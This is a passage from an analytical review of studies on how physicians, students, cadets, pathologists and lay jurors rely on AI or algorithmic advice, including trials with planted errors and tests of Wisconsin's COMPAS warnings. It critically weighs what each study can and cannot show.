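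The trial shows that 20 hours of teaching does not make physicians safe enough for a hospital to stop worrying about wrong advice. An organisation might otherwise treat a completed course as its safeguard. The result comes from 44 volunteers in one country who worked on written cases with a single model, so the size of the loss could be quite different elsewhere, though it would be surprising if it were zero.

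### Trained physicians with and without a language model

The same team had earlier tested whether access to a language model improves the diagnoses of trained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan, of whom 58 finished. All had taken the training, which according to LUMS lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use either GPT-4o with conventional resources or conventional resources alone, with 75 minutes for up to six cases.

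Physicians with the model scored an average of 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case, so the model improved physicians' scores without saving time.

The researchers planted no errors in this trial, and the physicians seem to have relied on the AI too little. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it, so on average they would have scored higher by copying its answers. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since a model can write complete lists of findings and next steps in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave some out. But part of it probably also comes from correct advice that physicians ignored or never asked for.

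The physicians still outperformed the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, and Qazi says that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed. The physicians would have done worse in those cases if a course had only made them more trusting, and their average score would have fallen if it had only made them more sceptical.

The team also draws a conclusion about training that the design can't support, though in the opposite direction from the newsletter's. They write at the end of the abstract that the results underscore "the critical need for AI education". But both groups had that education, so the 27.5 points measure the benefit of having the model. Untrained physicians might have gained more from it, less, or about the same.

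A similar trial in the United States allows an indirect comparison, because its physicians had not taken a comparable course. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). Among trained physicians, access to a model added 27.5 points. The larger gain may be due to training, but the two results come from separate trials. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also suggests that the benefits of a language model may be stronger when physicians also receive AI-literacy training.

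However, the trained physicians with a model scored 71.4%, no better than the 76% of the untrained Americans with one. Nearly all of the contrast comes from the physicians without a model, who scored 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. Training could explain this contrast, but so could differences in country, medical education, cases and perhaps grading. Scores also varied between the Lahore team's own trials. Trained physicians using unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 71.4% in the trial on access and 84.9% in the trial with planted errors, although both groups had taken a course of the same length. Since similar physicians' scores differed by more than 13 points between these trials, a comparison across continents is weak evidence about the effect of a course.

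### Adding a nudge to the training

If trained physicians still accept wrong advice, hospitals might add a nudge at the moment of decision. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June, tested this approach. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI literacy worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. This time everyone received errors in three of the six cases, and the researchers randomly assigned the nudge.

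The intervention had two components. Physicians read a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, intended to give them a realistic starting expectation. For each case, three language models from different families also rated the accuracy of the recommendation, and physicians saw the average rating as a number and as a traffic light. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = .016). The interval's lower end is close to zero, so the true effect could be small. ClinicalTrialsFinder's copy of the registry entry lists a planned enrollment of 50, so the researchers enlarged the trial by almost half. This would be a problem only if they did it after looking at the results, because adding participants until a difference becomes significant produces false positives.

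The case-specific signal is probably the more useful component, though the trial can't separate the effects of the two. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the students who best estimated their aid's error rate had followed its wrong advice most often, whereas a red light on a case shows the physician that this case needs a closer look. But such a signal is useful only if its source is reliable, and even an accurate one may not change behavior. The students in the ship simulator saw percentages that correctly indicated where the aid was weak, and these made no significant difference to how they used it.

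The nudge may also have worked better in this trial than it would in clinical practice. The researchers had deliberately altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so three other models had a good chance of detecting the errors. When a model makes a mistake of its own, because a case is misleading or the medical literature is thin, models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake and turn the light green, giving physicians more reason to trust a wrong diagnosis. A trial using errors that ChatGPT had made on its own would show how often this happens.

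The result is indirect evidence about training. The control group had also taken the training and scored lower, so training left room for improvement. Nobody knows whether the nudge would work as well on untrained physicians, who might not understand what a rating by other models means. The result also doesn't show that the nudge recovers half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the physicians and the model were different. The 2026 trial also had no group that received only good advice, so it couldn't measure the total loss.

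### A lecture for medical students

Few medical schools can spare 20 hours for AI, so most students will get something closer to a lecture and an exercise. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried this with second-year students who had not yet started clinical training. After an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students worked on a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after they had access to the chatbot, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

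Of the 185 students, 65 ranked the diagnoses more accurately after using the chatbot, 94 did not change in accuracy, and 26 (14%) became less accurate despite having heard about AI's limits beforehand. The students who had done worst on their own gained the most, partly because those who start near the top of a scale can't rise much.

This result also shows that people can make mistakes with AI after being taught about it, but not what the teaching achieved, because all the students attended the lecture. It is also a less direct measure of overreliance than the planted errors. A student's ranking can get worse because the chatbot was wrong or because the student misread a sound answer, and a change in accuracy doesn't show which.

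Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish helpful from harmful influence reliably. Their evidence is that students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. This seems a little unfair, because the students were asked how much the AI had influenced them, and a student who gave up the right diagnosis because of the AI would be correct to answer "a lot". To find out whether students can recognise harmful influence, researchers would have to ask them, before revealing the diagnosis, whether the AI had made their answer better or worse.

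Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework on AI with practice on cases and a teacher-led discussion. The discussion may be the most valuable part if it shows students where the chatbot misled them.

### Measuring both kinds of error in physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports separately how physicians treat right and wrong advice, which a single score for diagnostic reasoning does not show. Forty-six physicians gave 736 answers without and with the help of a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and nearly five times as many answers changed for the better as for the worse. When a physician was wrong and the model right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time.

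When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 34% without one. But they also resisted wrong answers in only 35% of cases, compared with 92%. These shares give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 without a citation and 0.35 with one, so physicians became much more willing to follow the advice and worse at telling whether it was right. Citations may not have caused all of this, because wrong answers that come with a supporting source may be more plausible mistakes.

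Asking a chatbot for its sources is standard advice, and the Estonian pupils' text included a similar tip to ask for its reasoning. If physicians stop checking once they see a source, asking for sources could increase overreliance. A better lesson would teach them to open the source and look for the patient's actual circumstances in it, though this takes longer.

### What a medical trial of training would need

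No medical trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to AI-literacy training or no training and then measured how much wrong AI advice each group accepted. Related trials vary something other than training. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions a trial by Teng and colleagues that aimed to find out how susceptible 111 pre-clinical students were to plausible errors from a language model, not whether teaching protects them.

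The most obvious design would extend the Lahore trial to four groups by giving both trained and untrained physicians either flawed or unaltered advice. The effect of training on overreliance would be how much less flawed advice lowers accuracy among trained physicians than among untrained ones. Such a difference between differences is hard to measure precisely. If flawed advice lowered top-choice accuracy by 27 points among untrained physicians and 18 among trained ones, researchers would need around 300 physicians to detect this benefit reliably, judging by the uncertainty in the Lahore results. That is almost seven times as many as took part in the trial.

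A simpler trial would give every physician the same mixture of right and wrong advice and randomise only the course. Researchers could then compare overreliance and underreliance in the two groups without a group that sees only good advice. In at least some cases, they should ask physicians for a diagnosis before showing the AI's answer. The untrained group could first take an unrelated course of the same length, then the AI course after the testing. More than 170 physicians took part in the Lahore team's three trials after a long course, so recruiting enough of them seems feasible.

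## Comparisons of people with more and less knowledge of AI

Trials with an untrained group take time and money, so some researchers have instead compared people who already know more about AI with people who know less. These comparisons can be much larger than randomised trials of training. But the two groups also tend to differ in education, age, confidence and interest in technology, and any of these could affect how they treat AI advice.

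### A survey in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

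They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Familiarity, such as having read about AI in the news, counted for two-fifths of the score. Experience, such as having written code or used AI applications, counted for another two-fifths, and two quiz questions about AI counted for the remaining fifth.

People who scored lowest on knowledge of AI switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% among the highest scorers. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overestimate it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to question it.

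The results support this account less than the curve suggests, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The curve therefore shows how much the AI influenced people, not how much wrong advice they accepted. An additional analysis comes closer to measuring how well people told right advice from wrong. Among people who had got fewer than three practice rounds right, the share of consequential switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

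The fall in switching at the highest scores also depends on very few people. Only 25 of 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions fully right. The 16% is the fitted curve's value at a score of 1, which nobody reached. The highest score was at most 0.9, where the curve gives about 19%, almost the same rate as for people with no background in AI. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but about three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.32, so for most respondents it links more background in AI only to more switching. Horowitz and Kahn's plot of the plain averages, without control variables, peaks at a lower score, near the median of about 0.2, so the position of the turning point depends on the method.

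The survey compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone as they learned, so the curve does not show that a short course would make people over-rely on AI by taking them from no knowledge to a little. The Estonian pupils who read a short text about ChatGPT rejected more correct advice than the control group, which is the opposite of what the curve would predict.

Skill at the task mattered at least as much as knowledge of AI. People who had got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who had got every practice round right. That gap is slightly larger than the gap between the levels of AI knowledge with the lowest and highest switching rates.

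### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examines whether future military officers are more or less prone to automation bias than the public. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, which teaches all its cadets about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

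The researchers analysed acceptance of wrong AI advice only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features.

| | Cadets (236) | Public (702) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
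| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average score for background in AI | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also switched less overall, although Kahn and colleagues give two sets of figures without reconciling them. The rates are 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the descriptive tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the text. In both sets, the cadets' rate is a little over half the public's.

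The figures for right advice are hard to interpret. The adviser was right in about half of the rounds, so if people rejected right advice in 45% of all rounds, they rejected about 90% of the right advice they got. That is implausible. The count probably includes people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the advice, so it is a poor measure of underreliance. This matters because researchers found underreliance in an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

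The counts allow a rough check of whether the cadets were simply sceptical of all advice. If the advice was right in exactly half of the rounds, both groups switched after about a tenth of the right advice, while the cadets switched much less often than the other group after wrong advice. The cadets would then have been better at telling right advice from wrong. But the estimate for the cadets rests on about 30 switches, and it does not show why their judgment was better.

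Kahn and colleagues did not test any training. They write that the training cadets receive appears to make appropriate use more likely, but that they cannot definitively prove this and that the cause is beyond the scope of the paper. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they say the results suggest that educational interventions and training can mitigate some of the biases.

### Other explanations for the cadets' results

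West Point selects its students, and its cadets differed from the public sample before they saw an algorithm's advice. More of them were men (72%, compared with 43% of the public sample) and more had a background in science or engineering (59%, compared with 36%). They were also better at recognising aircraft. During practice they were right 77% of the time, while the public was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

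A difference in skill alone could produce a gap of the observed size. Suppose both groups have the same attitude to AI: they consider switching only when they are unsure of their own answer, and then follow wrong advice 40% of the time. If cadets are unsure in 20% of rounds and the public in 45%, cadets will switch in 8% of the rounds with wrong advice and the public in 18%. These figures almost exactly match the adjusted estimates.

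The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy. But five practice rounds measure skill imprecisely. The rounds also had no time limit, so accuracy in them may not indicate how sure someone is of an aircraft's identity after ten seconds.

Motivation may also have contributed. Cadets expect to use such systems in combat, which gave them a reason to take the task seriously that online survey panelists lack. They also received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

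Military education covers much more than AI. Basic training and courses in warfighting and decision-making may teach cadets to commit to a judgment under time pressure. The cadets resisted human analysts about as much as they resisted the AI, which suggests a general effect of this kind, because lessons about how algorithms fail would not obviously make people warier of a human colleague.

The two surveys were also three years apart, with the public answering in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common among students. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI changed little in that time, but also attribute some of the cadets' higher scores to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. Cadets were less inclined than the public to agree that AI is more accurate than humans. Seeing chatbots make mistakes during those three years could explain this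 difference just as well as a course could.

The strongest evidence against the AI-training explanation is that background in AI did not significantly predict whether people followed wrong advice in the study's regression, once the researchers accounted for which group people belonged to. If the cadets had resisted wrong advice because they knew more about AI, people with higher scores for AI background should have resisted it more. The score covers only general familiarity, experience and two quiz questions, so it may be too crude to detect such an effect. In that case, it also can't support the claim that knowledge of AI made the difference.

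Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports on the same study of 236 cadets and 702 members of the public. The study does not support the headline, because the researchers neither trained anyone nor compared cadets before and after a course. The article also describes the errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but participants only saw a recommendation that the survey attributed to an algorithm. Horowitz is more cautious in the article, saying the study suggests training "could be effective".

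West Point could test this properly with little effort, because the cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations. The academy could randomly choose half of the course's classes to receive a lesson on automation bias before the survey and give the others the lesson afterwards. Selection and military education would then affect both halves equally.

### AI literacy, confidence and checking

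People who know more about AI may also be too sure of the work they do with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They did better with AI but overestimated how well they had done. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

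In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that AI literacy might be very technical and is not really helping people interact fruitfully with AI. This is a reasonable worry for course designers, because people who think they have done well have little reason to check. However, people can misjudge their own scores without accepting wrong advice. Confident people may also be more likely to learn about AI, so the correlation between AI literacy and overconfidence doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

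Self-ratings can also be a poor guide to behavior. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires answered by the French pupils in their study may measure how competent the pupils feel rather than how they use a chatbot.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied who checks a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

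Checking the chatbot's answers was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 for none. People checked about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Chatbot literacy, measured by how well people said they knew seven AI-related terms, did not predict checking.

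When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of chatbot literacy. More literate people did not do significantly worse when the chatbot was right, so there was no clear sign that they distrusted the chatbot's answers in general. Yazan and colleagues therefore call chatbot literacy a protective factor against overreliance.

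Their own analysis of agreement does not clearly support this. More literate people were not significantly less likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer. To be right, participants had to reject that answer and find the correct one among the other three options. Literacy may have helped mainly with finding the correct answer rather than with noticing that the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because more literate people are better at searching or judging sources.

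Participants rated their trust and literacy after the task, which also makes cause and effect hard to separate. Some had already caught the chatbot making mistakes and may have reported less trust as a result. Frequent chatbot users had both higher literacy and higher trust. When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher literacy gave more right answers, while those with higher trust gave fewer. A course that gets people to use chatbots more could raise both literacy and trust, which may be one reason why general measures of AI background predict so little.

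### Experience in the job

Studies of medical specialists suggest that professional experience, as distinct from knowledge of AI, helps reduce overreliance. A radiologist with 20 years of practice may know nothing about machine learning but still recognise that a program has misread a scan.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the clearest results, from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues ran with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

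| | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong, so a senior doctor's review is not a reliable safeguard by itself. The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, so the figures may not carry over to a real tool.

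Experience had an even stronger effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 such ratings with AI, so the very experienced readers' apparent resistance to the AI's errors could easily disappear in a larger study.

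Experienced professionals may also resist good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the predictions of a real AI model. In each session, participants had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

More experienced pathologists adjusted their estimates less towards the AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15 years. The difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced is substantial, given an average of about 0.5. But the analysis combines good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether experienced pathologists relied on the AI more appropriately or only less. Since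 the AI improved the group's estimates on average, experienced pathologists probably made some of their estimates less accurate by resisting it.

In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), a participant's estimate moved from the right side of a clinically important threshold of 25% tumour cells to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction also was. In 29 assessments, right advice corrected a wrong first answer. Because the 7% is a share of all assessments, not just those with wrong advice, it understates how often people followed wrong advice. But pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary considerably, and some participants might have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

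Selection can mislead here too, because the radiologists and pathologists still practising after 15 years may always have been more careful than those who left. Even if experience is the cause, no course can supply 15 years of it. Hospitals can still preserve doctors' chances to gain that experience, for example by having junior radiologists read some scans without AI and then discuss them with a senior colleague. If AI drafts every reading from a doctor's first day, the doctor might not learn enough to notice when a draft is wrong.

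## Experiments on warnings about court risk scores

Experience may help less when there is nothing to check the advice against, as with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. In Wisconsin, judges who receive such predictions also get a short text on the predictions' limits. This is about the least training an institution could give, and judges read it just when they need it. Researchers have tested the text, or parts of it, on lay people.

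### The Loomis case and its warnings

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender, included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score, and sentenced him to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

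Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not check the score's accuracy, because the company that developed COMPAS keeps the calculation secret. The court upheld his sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and five cautions:

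- The developer does not disclose how the program weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
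- The developer intended COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The justices expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but nothing in the opinion indicates that anyone had tested this. The cautions run to fewer than 150 words. Four of them give judges a reason to trust every score a little less but don't help them identify which scores are wrong. The caution about minority offenders is more specific, since a judge could use it to doubt a high score for a black defendant. The opinion also cites an analysis in which COMPAS wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often than black defendants, but the cautions don't mention this error. They also omit the score's accuracy, so a judge could read them without learning whether it is right in 55% or 95% of cases.

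### How much a prediction influences people

A warning about a score can only prevent harm if the score influences people. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, measured this influence with 103 Americans recruited online, 74% of whom said they had served on a jury. Participants read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, that gave each defendant's sex, age, charge and previous convictions. They predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, then saw a program's prediction and could change their answer.

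The researchers replaced the COMPAS score with a model of their own, trained on the county's records, because it is unclear exactly what a COMPAS score represents. They told participants each time that the program was right for 68% of defendants, close to COMPAS's accuracy. The paper states that Wisconsin requires judges to receive such a figure, but none of the five cautions contains one.

Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%), in 340 cases to agree with the program. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report accuracy and overall agreement, and these are enough to work out how participants treated right and wrong predictions:

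| | Before seeing the prediction | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 73% | 79% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 68% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| d′ | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The calculation assumes that the program was wrong about 16 of the 50 defendants. This number follows from the counts of answers, which imply that the program predicted reoffending for 16 defendants, although the paper's text gives 18.

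Participants accepted 75% of the program's wrong predictions, but in 68% of these cases they had made the same mistake before seeing its answer, so most of the apparent overreliance did not come from deferring to the program. Seeing the program's answer reduced disagreements with it by about a fifth, whether it was right or wrong. Participants could therefore hardly tell which predictions to follow, and their accuracy rose slightly only because the program was right more often than wrong.

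The participants would have done better to copy every prediction, which would have given them 68% accuracy. A warning that only made them follow the program less would have lowered their accuracy, so the purpose of a warning is less obvious than the court assumed.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to follow a prediction that a defendant will not reoffend than a prediction that he will. Their counts suggest that this is because participants' first answers disagreed with the program more often when it predicted no reoffending, which gave them more opportunities to switch. If anything, participants who disagreed were slightly more likely to switch when the program predicted reoffending (28%) than when it predicted no reoffending (22%).

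The researchers then tried to make the advice more useful. In one follow-up experiment, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended, which is far more feedback than judges get. This did not change how often they followed the program, whether most of its early predictions were right or wrong. In another, participants earned money for correct predictions, but their accuracy did not improve. They changed their predictions to match the program's more often only when the researchers paid them for agreeing with it. Each version had only about 20 participants, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit. Feedback may also have failed because the program's errors formed no pattern that anyone could recognise from a defendant's age, charge and record.

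### Adding the court's warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, gave the warnings required in Wisconsin to American lay people with jury experience. The 878 participants judged fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend and how confident they were. The warnings did not change whether participants granted bail or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended in the next two years.

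A warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing their bail decision, because bail is a yes-or-no question. Suppose someone refuses bail whenever the risk seems higher than 50%. If a warning lowers their estimate from 80% to 65%, they still refuse. The warning changes decisions only for defendants near the threshold, and it improves decisions only if it moves the right defendants across it. In sentencing, where judges choose a number of months or the conditions of supervision, a change in the estimate could have more effect. The Wisconsin court allows judges to consider the scores when setting conditions, so the lack of change in bail decisions may not show how the warnings affect sentencing there.

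Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested several possible reasons why the cautions failed. In case participants hadn't understood the legal language, they tried a version in plainer language, which produced essentially the same results. In case the cautions were too vague, they also told participants about the low accuracy of the predictions, which made no difference. The accuracy result also suggests that participants in the 2019 experiment would not have followed the program much more if nobody had told them its accuracy.

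The warnings still had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the prediction from the start, and so had no earlier decision they might cling to despite a warning. They also had no effect when more of the defendants had committed violent crimes, which would make a wrong release more serious.

Participants followed the advice significantly less when they saw strong graphical warnings, received feedback and were paid for being right. However, the drop came when the advice was closer to the truth. Feedback and payment without the graphics had only a small, weakly significant effect.

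This is worse than blanket scepticism because the additional rejections fell on the better advice. The participants became more likely to underrely on the program without gaining any protection from its mistakes. A possible reason is that a strong warning makes people rely on their own impressions, and a program is most useful when first impressions mislead. Someone shocked by a charge, for example, may refuse to believe a correct prediction that the defendant is unlikely to reoffend. Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined three measures, so their experiment can't show what the graphics would have done alone, but the result is a reason to doubt that making an ineffective warning more alarming will fix it.

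### The caution about minority offenders

An earlier experiment with COMPAS itself tested one of the five cautions. Researchers paid 225 crowd workers in the United States to predict whether 40 black and white defendants from Broward County would reoffend. One group of 75 saw only a description of each defendant, and another also saw the COMPAS score. The third saw both, with a note below each score saying that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

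The group without scores was right in 54.2% of cases, the group with scores in 51.0% and the group with the caution in 53.5%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judging by the reported p-value, the caution's true effect on accuracy could be anything from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 6. All three groups did much worse than COMPAS, which was right 65.0% of the time. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution.

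Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure of this caution's effect. Participants who took it seriously would lower their estimates for black defendants only, which could prevent some unjustified high ratings but cause some mistaken low ones. Accuracy might stay the same even if decisions about black defendants changed considerably. The researchers don't report how responses to the caution differed by defendants' race. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the outcomes come from police records, which don't distinguish defendants who reoffended without being caught from those who didn't reoffend.

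The same researchers then showed that scores can influence people strongly without making them more accurate. They lowered the COMPAS scores of the same 40 defendants by up to 3 points for one group of participants and raised them by up to 3 points for the other. The average risk rating was 3.88 among participants who saw the lowered scores and 5.96 among those who saw the raised ones. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little.

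The influence looks much larger here than in the experiment where only 7.6% of predictions changed. This may be partly because those participants answered before seeing a score, and partly because a numerical rating can move towards a score while a yes-or-no prediction stays the same. The researchers did not combine the altered scores with any warning. Doing so would test the Loomis text better than measuring overall accuracy, because they would know how far and in which direction each score was misleading, and could see whether people who had read the cautions moved less towards it.

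### What lay participants can show about judges

The participants in these experiments were lay people, not judges. According to *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021), lay participants only make predictions, while experts make actual decisions, but studies of lay participants can still reveal general patterns in how people use algorithmic advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that lay participants are the better choice because judges differ in their experience with computer advice, their cases and their attitudes to detention. This is not a strong argument, because randomly assigning judges to groups would balance out these differences, as it does for lay people. The practical obstacle to studying judges is finding enough of them.

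Experience may not protect judges from being influenced by a score. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges threw a pair of loaded dice before choosing a prison sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average of five months, and those who rolled a high number gave eight. If numbers from dice can influence judges, numbers from an official report probably can too. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but they could look for the evidence on the scan.

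The short case descriptions are a bigger problem for applying the results to courts. Participants knew little about a defendant beyond age, sex, charge and record, which are much the same facts that a prediction program uses, so they had almost no information with which to correct its mistakes. A judge may know that a defendant has recently stopped drinking or found a job, and can question the lawyers. The caution that scores describe groups and not individuals encourages people to look for such circumstances, but the experiments' case descriptions included none. The warnings may therefore work better in court than they did online, although judges often have little time for each case.

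Participants also saw the warnings for the first time in a single online session. Judges in Wisconsin receive the same text with every COMPAS score, and over time they may come to understand it better or stop reading it. The results from crowd workers who saw the caution about minorities below 40 scores in a row give some reason to expect that judges will stop reading it, but those workers had a few dollars at stake and did not have to answer to anyone for their decisions.

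Wisconsin judges who use a risk score in sentencing must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and none of these experiments reproduced this duty. It could make a judge think about the case more carefully than a warning does, or it could lead a judge to find reasons afterwards for a decision that the score had already shaped. The judge who sentenced Loomis said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this even though the judge had not known of the five cautions. He may have been right, but he could not check by deciding the case again without having seen the score.

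Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wanted judges to discuss a risk tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered one. Judges would then have to use the cautions rather than just receive them, and an appeal court could check whether they had. They would also have to understand the tool. Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that the court had then refused a brief from the company that made it.

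## The randomised trial of AI training for judges in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to different courses on using an AI system. The participants were working judges from 118 districts, about half of the country's trial judiciary, whereas the experiments on Wisconsin's cautions recruited lay people. The researchers recorded how much the judges used the system, what they used it for and how many cases their courts resolved. They did not measure whether judges accepted wrong answers, so the trial offers only indirect evidence about overreliance.

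### The chatbot and the courses

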